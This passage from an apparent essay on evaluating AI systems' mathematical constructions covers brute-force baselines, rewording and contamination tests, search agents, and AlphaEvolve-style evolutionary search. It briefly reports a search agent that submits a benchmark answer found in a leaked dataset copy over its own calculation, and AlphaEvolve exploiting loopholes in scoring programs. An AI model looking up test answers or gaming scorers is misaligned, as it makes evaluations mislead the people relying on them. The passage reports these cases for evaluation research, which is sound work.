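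Formatting errors also lower measured accuracy. Models in the main experiment had up to two chances to correct an answer that the software could not read, and this feedback improved o3-mini's accuracy by 15 percent.

### Brute force and patterns from small cases

Balunović and colleagues also measured how much of the benchmark brute force alone could solve. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a single naive search program, which could run for two minutes, and did not let them revise it. Average accuracy was 7.0 percent with GPT-4o and 9.9 percent with Claude. A manual review found that most of the successes involved either luck or some real reasoning in the program.

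Those figures are low partly because the team had used such agents to find benchmark problems that were easy to brute-force and had adjusted those problems. The figures also depend on the early-2025 models that wrote the programs. A better programmer with the same two minutes would presumably solve more.

A second agent could solve small cases by brute force, look for a pattern and revise its program. It reached 11.9 percent with GPT-4o and 18.2 percent with Claude. The team kept the problems it solved because they considered generalizing from small cases to be meaningful reasoning.

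There is a good case for that decision. Mathematicians work this way all the time, and a rule found in small cases can produce objects far beyond the reach of the search that suggested it. In another of the team's case studies, o1 had to find pairs of positive integers x < y with

∛(7x² − 13xy + 7y²) = |x − y| + 1

Writing d for y − x turns this into a quadratic equation in x, which has an integer solution only if 4d³ − 15d² + 12d + 4 is a perfect square. Both o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking typically reached this condition and started trying small values of d. o1 found 6, 12, 20 and 30, recognized them as products of consecutive integers, and went on to solve every variation. Gemini missed some values. In the published attempt, it listed 6, 20, 30, 90 and 1000, guessed that d grows by factors of 3 or 10, and failed.

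Recognizing the pattern took some insight, but o1's published answer does not explain why the pattern continues. The explanation is short:

4d³ − 15d² + 12d + 4 = (d − 2)²(4d + 1)

Apart from d = 2, the left side is a perfect square exactly when 4d + 1 is also a perfect square, which happens exactly when d is a product of two consecutive integers. The verifier accepts the same pairs whether a system derived the answer by finding this factorization or correctly conjectured it by extrapolating from four values.

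The team's main illustration of the second agent is less favorable to its argument. The problem asks for a number n with exactly 60 divisors between √n and 2√n. GPT-4o first tried every number up to a million and ran out of time. It then reasoned that the number should have many divisors, and searched only products of the primes from 2 to 13 with each exponent between 1 and 4. That left 4,096 candidates, and the program returned

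6,985,199,471,250 = 2 × 3 × 5⁴ × 7² × 11³ × 13⁴

GPT-4o had used a standard fact about divisors to make a search feasible, rather than finding a pattern in small cases. This is similar to trying only divisors of the form 134k + 1 on Cole's number.

The robust scores also make it less likely that most of the successes came from general rules. With Claude, the second agent's average accuracy was 18.2 percent, but its robust accuracy was only 5.8 percent, or seven problems. If the agent had usually found a rule that works for every parameter, the two figures should be closer, although it had to find the rule again for each variation and may sometimes have missed it.

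Keeping these problems in the benchmark was reasonable, since removing them would also have removed cases of real insight. Treating every success as reasoning was less justified, because the successes mix brute-force enumeration and derivation in proportions that the score does not measure.

### Rewording the problems

Balunović and colleagues tested separately whether models recognize the wording of a problem, which changing the parameters does not test. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions and compared each model's accuracy on the original and rewritten versions. The comparison covered 12 models but left out o1 and o3-mini, the two strongest.

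Only o1-mini showed a noticeable difference. It did 4.0 ± 3.6 percentage points worse on the reworded questions, where the margin is two standard errors. If wording made no difference, a single test would show a gap at least this large with a probability of about 0.026, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But this was one of 12 tests. If the tests were independent and no model had memorized anything, at least one would show a gap of two standard errors or more about 43 percent of the time. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to about 0.004, and o1-mini's result was no longer significant because meeting it would have required a gap of about 5.2 points.

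The verdict on o1-mini depended on the revised problem set as well as on the correction for multiple tests. In the earlier version of the paper, Balunović and colleagues reported a gap of 4.7 ± 3.2 points and called it significant without correcting for multiple tests. That gap is about 2.9 standard errors, and would narrowly have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 13 models tested at the time.

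The test detects only memory that depends on the wording. A model that recognizes the matrix problem in any phrasing and remembers (i − j)² would do equally well on both versions.

### Grading the object and the proof separately

An evaluator can also ask a model to explain its construction. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad combinatorics problems from 2000 to 2025. All require a proof, and half also require a concrete object, usually for a fixed parameter such as n = 33. A program checks the object, and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the proof at 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The team audited 50 of these grades by hand, accepting 45, considering four debatable and rejecting one.

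If the object fails the check, a proof score of 7 drops to 6 and a score of 6 drops to 1. A valid object never raises the score. Some problems accept a short Python expression as the object, so a model can describe more than a thousand cable-car lines with a single rule, without the risk of miscopying one.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, with four attempts per problem. GPT-5.5 came first, with an average of 65.4 percent over all 100 problems. On the 50 problems that require an object, the separate results for six of the models were as follows:

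| Model | Average proof score | Valid objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.9% | 15.0% |

The two columns use different scales, so small differences between them mean little. Still, Qwen3.6-35B produced valid objects about as often as one would expect from a model much better at writing proofs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that proving and constructing are distinct capabilities. They also note that Kimi K2.6, though far behind GPT-5.5 on proof-only problems, beat it by 83.7 to 77.7 percent on construction problems when only the best of four attempts counted. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the lead amounts to three problems out of 50 and GPT-5.5 was ahead on the average of all attempts.

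Repeated attempts at an unchanged problem also help to interpret robust accuracy. GPT-5.5 fully solved 68 percent of the construction problems in at least one of four attempts but only 42 percent in all four. A model can therefore fail some variations of a problem simply because it is inconsistent.

An answer can contain a valid construction and a poor proof. In one problem, the task is to find every n for which a certain set of moves can fill squares of an n × n board with stones and then leave the board empty again. The answer is the multiples of 3. Kimi K2.6 gave a valid construction for n = 81 but scored 1 out of 7 for its proof. When it tried to show that other sizes are impossible, it wrote that its equations gave "no contradiction yet" and then asserted one without deriving it. The missing part of the proof concerns those other sizes, so Kimi may still have understood why its construction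 for 81 works.

The reverse happened with a problem about covering polygons with dominoes. GPT-5.5 earned full marks for proving that every polygon that dominoes can cover has exactly one covering of a certain kind, but the object it submitted failed the check. It proved that such a covering exists by taking the largest of a set of functions that correspond to the coverings. This does not require writing out a covering, so the failed check does not undermine the proof.

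In another answer, GPT-5.5 had to find the smallest possible number of increasing paths in a numbered grid. It proved the lower bound correctly, then claimed that an unspecified "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" attains it. It failed to produce a valid object, which exposed a gap in the argument, and its score dropped from 6 to 1.

Qwen3.6-35B went wrong by generalizing from small cases. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. The model asserted that the minimum for an n × n grid is 2n − 2 when n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and concluded that the answer is 4,048. The correct answer is 2,112. The formula fails at n = 4, where it gives six tiles but five are enough, with a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes arranged around it like a pinwheel.

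A written proof gives an evaluator more to examine than a constructed object does, but it does not rule out recall, because a model that has memorized a published construction may also have memorized its proof. Zhang and colleagues took their problems from public competitions and warn that some may be in the models' training data.

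## Tests for contamination by known constructions

To find out whether a model has trained on a problem, an evaluator can search the training data for the problem and its answer. When the developer keeps the data private, the evaluator can test the model for signs that it has seen the problem and answer before. Both approaches work best on long passages of distinctive text, but a construction is often a small object that can be written in many ways.

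### One graph in many forms

The Petersen graph has ten vertices (points) and 15 edges (lines between them). It is 3-regular, meaning that every vertex has exactly three edges, and its shortest cycles have five edges. The usual drawing is a pentagon around a five-pointed star, with five spokes between them. If the vertices of the pentagon are 0 to 4 and those of the star are 5 to 9, the edges are

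0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0
0–5, 1–6, 2–7, 3–8, 4–9
5–7, 7–9, 9–6, 6–8, 8–5

A textbook may instead define the graph by a rule. The vertices are the ten pairs of numbers from 1 to 5, and an edge joins two pairs when they have no number in common. For example, the neighbors of {1, 2} are {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}. The rule and the list define the same graph but have no text in common.

Two edge lists for the graph will rarely agree either. There are 10! ways to number the vertices, and because the graph has 120 symmetries, these produce 10!/120 = 30,240 different sets of edges. The 15 edges in each set can appear in any order, with either endpoint first, so the number of possible lists is

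30,240 × 15! × 2^15 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21

The same construction can also answer different questions. The Petersen graph is the largest 3-regular graph in which every vertex is within two steps of every other. Among 3-regular graphs that stay connected when any one edge is removed, it is also the smallest with no cycle through all its vertices, and the smallest whose edges need four colors if edges that meet must have different colors. A model that read about the coloring problem could answer the question about cycles from memory, although the two questions share almost no wording. A rewording test like MathConstruct's would not detect this recall.

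A program can quickly decide whether two ten-vertex graphs are the same up to relabeling, so an evaluator can compare a system's answer with a known one even if their vertices are numbered differently. Searching a training corpus for a known graph is much harder, because the program would first have to recognize that a paragraph, a formula or an image describes a graph.

### When a match with a published object is evidence

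By Bayes' rule, a match between a system's answer and a previously published object suggests copying only if the match is more likely when a system copies the object than when it derives it.

A match with a known construction is not evidence of contamination if there is only one correct answer, as with Cole's factors. Another example is a 3-regular graph with ten vertices and no cycle shorter than five. Any vertex has three neighbors, each of which has two further neighbors. These six outer vertices are all different, because any overlap would create a cycle of three or four edges. That accounts for all 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 vertices. Each outer vertex still needs two edges, which can only go to other outer vertices, so the six form either two triangles, which are not allowed, or a single ring. Two outer vertices that share an inner neighbor cannot be next to each other on the ring, because that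 would create a triangle, or two steps apart, because that would create a cycle of four edges. They must therefore be opposite each other, which leaves only the Petersen graph.

Even when a problem has several solutions, a match with a published construction is not necessarily evidence of recall. For example, there are exactly three smallest 3-regular graphs whose shortest cycle has ten edges. Each has 70 vertices, and all three are in the literature, so a correct answer always matches a published graph.

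With 20 vertices instead of ten, the original problem has 5,783 connected solutions. If a system that derives its answer were equally likely to produce any of them, it would have a 1 in 5,783 chance of matching a particular published one. A system that copied the published solution would match it nearly every time, so a match would be strong evidence of copying.

But solvers aren't equally likely to give each possible answer. A natural approach is to imitate the drawing of the Petersen graph, with an outer ring of ten vertices, ten spokes, and edges between inner vertices that are k places apart. Setting k = 1 creates cycles of four edges, and k = 5 leaves the inner vertices one edge short, but k = 2, 3 and 4 all work. A solver who picks one of these three at random will produce the k = 2 graph, the skeleton of the dodecahedron, one time in three, and one who tries small values first will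 produce it every time. The match then favors copying by a factor of at most three, instead of 5,783.

An evaluator could estimate the right factor by giving the problem to people who have not seen the published solution and counting how many produce the same one. This may take many attempts, and people may not approach the problem the way an AI system does.

Arbitrary details can be evidence of recall even when the object is unique. If a published edge list numbers the Petersen graph's vertices haphazardly, a system that numbered them at random would have a 1 in 30,240 chance of reproducing the same set of edges. The numbering in the list above is weaker evidence because it follows an obvious convention, going around the pentagon and then around the star.

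A failure to match is weak evidence against recall, because a system that has memorized the graph as a drawing, or as the rule about pairs, will assign new labels when it writes out the edges.

### Searching training data for equivalent problems

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for contamination that goes beyond shared wording. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that shares the logical core of a test problem, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test problem. The definition includes more general problems that can be solved by the same algorithm. By this definition, a page about coloring the edges of the Petersen graph could well count as a duplicate of the question about cycles.

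The team searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a random 1 percent of the much larger pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. A separate model converted each text into a vector, so that similar texts had nearby vectors. For each test problem, the team took up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each one duplicated the problem.

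A search found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The best single standard filter, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates. All the standard filters combined removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent.

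Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because the judge missed duplicates. In a hand-labeled sample, it overlooked 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of pairs that were not duplicates. At a rate of 5.5 percent, a problem with 100 candidates and no duplicates would get at least one false match more than 99 percent of the time. The team had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, so the 76 percent figure depends on how well that second check worked. The finding that 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match is safer, because it gave the judge far fewer chances to err. The MBPP result is also secure, because about 40 percent of the close matches there were duplicates.

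Finding no copy of a construction in a sample of the corpus would prove much less. If the corpus contains m copies, a random 1 percent sample misses all of them with probability 0.99^m, which is 99 percent for one copy, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for about 300. Yet a large model may memorize a sequence that appears only once in its training data. The calculation also assumes that the search would detect every copy in the sample, which is doubtful for a graph that appears as a picture.

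### What training on equivalents does to scores

The presence of a duplicate does not show that a model benefits from it. To measure the benefit, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems and tested it on both halves. The results below are for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles written as stories.

| Benchmark | Extra training material | Score before | Duplicated half | Other half |
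|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped the model mostly with those same problems, as one would expect from recall. On MuSR the model improved just as much on problems whose duplicates it had not seen, so it must have learned something about the type of puzzle and not only particular answers. Some of this improvement may have come from the worked solutions in the training material, which were written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Training on texts that were similar to the test problems, but not copies, barely changed the scores on either benchmark.

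The team calls such gains shallow generalization if they do not extend to related benchmarks. The evidence that they are shallow is mixed. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on MuSR's companion benchmark, close to the 24 percent expected from guessing, and did not improve, but a test that difficult might not show a real improvement. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a related programming benchmark from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, which looks like real learning. Semantic duplicates brought almost no gain on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and one version lowered the scores by more than eight points.

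The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given MBPP problem. In a further experiment, they added semantic duplicates of half of MuSR to the training data at the same rate. After ten passes through the data, three contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between the fifth and tenth passes.

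None of these benchmarks requires mathematical constructions, so the percentages may not apply to tests that do. But the MuSR result matters for any evaluator who holds back some problems as a control. Training on equivalents of the other problems can improve a model's performance on the held-back ones, even if it has no answers to the held-back ones to recall.

### Looking for traces in the model

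Most developers don't publish their training data. Without it, outsiders can still try *membership inference*, judging from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a given text. Many such methods rely on the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the text, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, trained the model to reproduce the suspected text. In their mathematics experiments, the model receives a problem and the first quarter of its published solution, then writes 32 continuations. Training rewards each continuation for its similarity to the rest of the real solution or to one of seven solutions to other problems, whichever is closest. These decoys keep the reward from simply teaching the model the real solution. After 100 rounds of training,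 the researchers measure how closely new continuations match the real solution. They expect a model to reconstruct a solution more easily if its original training data included that solution.

To test this, Yin and colleagues deliberately contaminated an open model, Tulu 2 7B, by training it on problems from AIME, an American competition, or from a collection called Olympia Math. They mixed in other data so that these problems made up 10 percent of the total. They then compared these problems with others they had left out from the same sources. The results are in AUROC, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen training problem scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so guessing gives 50.

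| Problems | Model trained on | Reconstruction | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIME | Original text | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| AIME | Paraphrases | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| Olympia Math | Original text | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Olympia Math | Paraphrases | 68.5 | 60.1 |

The method's main strength is that it still works when the model has seen only a paraphrase. This is closer to how constructions appear, since they are rarely worded the same way twice. Even so, at 70.5 the new problem scores higher than the training problem in about three comparisons out of ten.

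The higher AIME figure is hard to interpret. The training problems came from 2021 to 2024 and the new ones all from 2025, so a detector could partly be detecting differences between years. The split for Olympia Math was random, but the team also trained that model at a lower learning rate, which would leave fainter traces. Elsewhere in the paper, the method scored 92.4 at identifying scientific papers in Olmo 3's pretraining data, where the new papers were at least two years younger. It scored only 60.6 with another model on pairs of Wikipedia articles that the dataset's makers chose to reduce date differences. The samples are also small, since each AIME test used 16 problems of each kind and each Olympia Math test used 32 of each. A single test of either size has a standard error of about seven points, although averaging over several tests reduces it somewhat.

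Reconstruction would also produce false positives on problems with a standard solution. A model that can derive the solution to the ten-vertex graph problem may well write something close to the published argument even if that argument was not in its training data. Yin and colleagues worry less about false positives when a model was trained on an equivalent text, since that can be contamination too, but this does not cover a model that derived the argument itself. False negatives are likely when the evaluator tests the wrong text. For example, a test for a page that lists the Petersen graph's edges might miss a model that learned the graph from the rule about pairs. The method also requires retraining the model, which outsiders cannot do without access to its weights.

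Contamination that arises naturally may be harder to detect than contamination that researchers add on purpose. For *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) assembled 100 problems, half of them from a collection of mathematical web pages on which four open models had trained. Mathis wrote the other problems or took them from offline German textbooks and recent online posts and competitions. None of six types of detector reliably distinguished the two halves. The best detector was right in 56 percent of 120 test predictions across the four models (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 64 percent).

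The test was too small to rule out a modestly useful detector, and Mathis did not try active reconstruction. But if half the problems are contaminated, and a detector is right 56 percent of the time on both contaminated and clean problems, a problem it labels clean still has a 44 percent chance of being contaminated.

Even a correct detection of contamination would not show how a model reached its answer. Mathis found that the models solved 28 percent of the contaminated problems and 20 percent of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model can train on a solution and fail to use it, or solve the problem another way.

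### A memorized catalog of rules

All of these tests check for a problem, its answer or a close equivalent. A system can also memorize the set of possible rules behind a family of problems, and then even a new instance does little to rule out recall.

In a 2026 competition, more than 4,000 teams trained small add-ons for the same NVIDIA language model. The model had to solve puzzles without internet access or external programs, in at most 7,680 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In one type of puzzle, a hidden rule turns one string of eight bits into another. The model sees seven to ten examples and has to apply the rule to a new string. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports that the winning team worked out every coherent rule in advance, wrote each as a sequence of eight smaller rules, one per output bit, and trained the model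 to memorize all 5,238 sequences. Given a puzzle, the model roughly guesses each bit's rule, recalls the nearest memorized sequences and checks them against the examples.

The team did much the same for puzzles that replace the digits of equations with symbols and also hide the arithmetic operations. A naive search could involve about 5 × 10^10 combinations. Their catalog lists 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with the digits and operations that could produce it. One pattern is ABCCCDD, in which the two-digit numbers AB and CC give the result CDD. If the operation is ordinary addition, the only possibility is 89 + 11 = 100. A model that has memorized this can fill in four digits without searching, and then only has to check them against the other equations.

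The winners scored 0.92 out of 1, against a median of 0.85, and reached 91.57 percent on puzzles they had held back from training. Patel takes the second figure as evidence that the model had not merely memorized individual puzzles. That is right, but testing on held-back puzzles reveals little about recall of the rules. The inputs for seven examples can be chosen in more than 10^16 ways, so almost every bit puzzle is new, but the rule behind it is still one of 5,238, which amounts to only about 12 unpredictable bits. Searching the training data for the test puzzles would find nothing, and a perfect membership test would correctly show that the model had never seen them.

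Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. In NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, the organizers recommend the approach, as long as a model stores "reusable structure, not final answers". People who know their multiplication tables work in a similar way. For an evaluator who wants to measure derivation, however, using the catalog is recall followed by a short enumeration, because the team's own programs did the derivation before the test.

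An evaluator who suspects that a system relies on a catalog of rules can set puzzles that need a rule outside it. In the bit puzzles, each output depends on at most three shifted or rotated copies of the input, so the evaluator could use a rule that combines four. A system that relies entirely on the catalog should fail, but a system with a genuine but narrow method might fail too.

Patel tried to teach the model to do the search itself. A conventional search program solved 71 percent of the symbol puzzles whose operation appears in the examples, but models trained on written-out versions of such searches, in eleven different designs, solved only 1 to 7 percent. When Patel revealed which symbol stood for which digit, removing the need to search for the digits, accuracy rose from 3 to 57 percent. These results come from a single competition with a tight limit on length, and a system that can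 run code could execute the search program instead. The model could learn some search, since training it on its own successful attempts raised its accuracy on the bit puzzles from 53 to 68 percent.

The failed attempts often looked like searches. The arithmetic was correct on 97 to 100 percent of lines, but the decision to keep or drop a candidate followed from it only 16 to 57 percent of the time. In one case the model needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. Written steps that resemble a search are therefore weak evidence that the model searched.

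## Recorded runs with web search and code

When a system opens a web page or runs a program, the host computer can log the event independently of what the model writes. This makes lookup and enumeration easier to study than recall, if someone keeps the logs and lets evaluators read them.

### Agents that find test answers online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on public benchmarks and logged every source the agents retrieved. A program then scanned the logs for copies of the benchmarks on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3.4 percent of the questions. The rate was about 1 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9 and 4.2 percent on GPQA,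 a set of science questions.

In one HLE run, the agent calculated an answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer. One of the three agents scored about 20 points higher on the questions for which it had retrieved a copy than on the rest. The gap could also mean that those questions were easier, so the team blocked HuggingFace and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. The effect on the overall score is small, because even a drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4 percent of the questions would change it by only half a point.

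Other websites may leak answers too. When Han and colleagues allowed only pages dated before a benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. The excluded pages may have contained the answers, legitimate information, or both. The 3 percent figure also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a HuggingFace link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

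Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks anywhere on the web. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that exposes its full run record, on six medical benchmarks, and used a language model to judge whether the fetched material gave away the answer. On one benchmark also labeled by hand, this judge found 83.3 percent of the leaks and had no false positives. The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark built from Indian medical entrance exams, but to only about 1 percent of those in the more recent MedXpertQA.

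The team also tracked the agent's provisional answers from turn to turn. On MedMCQA, these were correct 19 percent of the time on the turn when the agent encountered a leaked answer and 79 percent of the time one turn later. Part of that increase is an artifact of counting turns without a provisional answer as wrong. Pages that contained the question but not the answer did not consistently help.

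Neither team tested construction problems. Lookup could be even more effective on these, since an agent that can run a verifier can immediately confirm that an object it looked up is correct.

### What the logs can rule out

Suppose a system returns Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 and its fetch log is empty. If the log is complete, the system did not look up the factors during the run. It may still have recalled them, because recall would not appear in the log.

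A complete log must cover opened pages, search snippets, files, databases and calls to other services. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited web addresses for commercial agents. The evaluator must also recognize the answer in what the agent fetched, even if it appears there in a different form.

A fetched answer does not prove that the system needed it. On the first 100 questions of MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer in 60 cases. It got 99 questions right with web search and 97 without, so it answered at least 57 of those 60 correctly without search. An agent may also recall an answer and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises this possibility in its subtitle, "Are Search Agents Searching, or Just Verifying What They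 Already Know?" If the answer appears in the model's text before the agent opens a page, it did not come from that page.

Execution logs have a similar weakness. An evaluator can rerun a program that tries the numbers 134k + 1 in order and confirm that it stops at the factor 193,707,721. But if the loop starts at 193,700,000, the model probably had the factor before it wrote the program.

Outsiders rarely see such records. In October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to 372 long-standing mathematical problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its agents and published the agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the solutions. Publishing more would help auditors, but logs that contain benchmark answers can leak them further, as Han and colleagues point out. The forum post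 *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes another source of contamination, in which agents' searches interact with shared web infrastructure. Blocking the sites that host datasets would not stop it, because it can happen without anyone uploading the test.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with large amounts of ordinary computation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. When they wanted a good object for one particular case, they used what they call search mode:

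1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting program. The scoring program might count a graph's edges and subtract a penalty for each forbidden pattern.
2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far, together with any advice from the user, and writes a modified version.
3. The new program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and tries to improve on the best object found so far.
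4. The best object it finds determines the program's score.
5. High-scoring programs go back to the language model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

This arrangement takes advantage of the fact that checking a candidate is much faster than calling a language model. One call produces a program that can test millions of candidates, so a run with a thousand calls might test billions. Early programs tend to search widely, while later ones tend to make small adjustments, and the final object often comes from a chain of programs.

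The team reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most of the problems, improved on it for several and fell short on others. A rediscovery is hard to interpret because the language model's training data may have included the known solution. One example is the problem of finding the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The sets lie in a finite space, where each coordinate is a remainder on division by a prime p. For this problem the team used another mode, in which each program has to give a construction that works for many primes.

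In four dimensions, apart from trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's construction was identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional subspace and fairly similar inside it. Georgiev and colleagues call this a great example of finding deep structure, especially since the earlier paper "was not explicitly made available to AlphaEvolve". That rules out the prompt as the source, but not the language model's training data. The match might also have arisen without recall, if few constructions score as well. A full log of the intermediate programs could help distinguish these explanations, for instance by showing whether the published formula appeared all at once or emerged through many small changes.

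A very small hint can make a large difference. The team also looked for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. In such a set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. When the team told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without giving a construction, it immediately did better and eventually found several constructions of that quality. Stating the best known bound in a problem gives the system similar help.

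Advice from subject experts consistently improved AlphaEvolve's results. The system also exploited loopholes in some scoring programs, such as those that tested a condition on a whole function only at separate points. The team judges that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

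### Comparisons under equal budgets

A record set by such a system depends partly on the language model, the evolutionary procedure, the people who formulated the problem, and the computing time. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the evolutionary procedure contributes. They used nine problems from earlier AlphaEvolve work and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a comparable open-source system.

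The simplest alternative to ShinkaEvolve asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. It beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. The other alternative generates programs in batches, showing the model programs that ran successfully in the previous batch, chosen at random regardless of score. It won on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. The team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these counts do not establish that either alternative is better, but they suggest that elaborate selection of programs adds little on many of these problems.

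How people set up a problem mattered more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best known constant from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as the first.

Prompts may matter too. The team ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem three times with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, and three times with a minimal one. ShinkaEvolve reached the same bound in all three runs with hints and in one of the three without. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this favorable to the hints would occur one time in five even if the prompt made no difference.

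Extra computing time or knowledge may still be decisive on some problems. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found 593, while the three methods with $20 budgets found between 402 and 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

Both simple alternatives still use a language model to write the programs, so their success is not evidence against the model's contribution. To measure that contribution, an evaluator would have to change the model or replace it with a conventional search. Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models. On an inequality about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published bound but still cost less overall. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate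 constructions.

### New bounds and an old design

The Zarankiewicz number Z(m, n, 3, 3) is the largest number of 1s in an m × n table of 0s and 1s in which no three rows and three columns meet in nine 1s. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, attacked 44 unsolved cases with OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve. Each case cost between $15 and $30. They established three exact values for the first time:

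| Table size | Largest number of 1s |
|---|---:|
| 11 × 21 | 116 |
| 11 × 22 | 121 |
| 12 × 22 | 132 |

They also found lower bounds for the other 41 cases. Some are probably below the true value, since the search reached the true value in only four of the seven cases where it was already known.

The team published the seven programs that produced the three new values and reproduced the four known ones. Three programs repeatedly remove 1s at random and add others, and two use tables built from shifted copies of a pattern. The other two do little more than print a finished table. An evaluator would need the record of the programs that led up to these two to tell whether each table came from an earlier search or directly from the language model.

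All three new values also follow from a classical construction. The table has 11 rows, numbered 0 to 10, and the starting set is {1, 3, 4, 5, 9}, the nonzero remainders that squares leave on division by 11. Adding each number from 0 to 10 to the members of this set, wrapping from 10 back to 0, gives 11 sets. Each set gives a column with 1s in its five rows, and its complement gives a column with 1s in the other six. The result is an 11 × 22 table with 55 + 66 = 121 ones.

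To check the table, note that each row belongs to five of the 11 shifted sets and each pair of rows belongs to two. Suppose x of the sets contain three given rows. By inclusion and exclusion, the number that contain none of the three is

11 − 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 − x = 2 − x

The complement of each of these 2 − x sets contains all three rows. Any three rows therefore all have 1s in exactly x + (2 − x) = 2 columns, and a forbidden pattern needs three. Removing a column with five 1s leaves an 11 × 21 table with 116. Adding a twelfth row to the full 11 × 22 table, with a 1 in each of the 11 columns that came from the shifted sets, gives a 12 × 22 table with 132.

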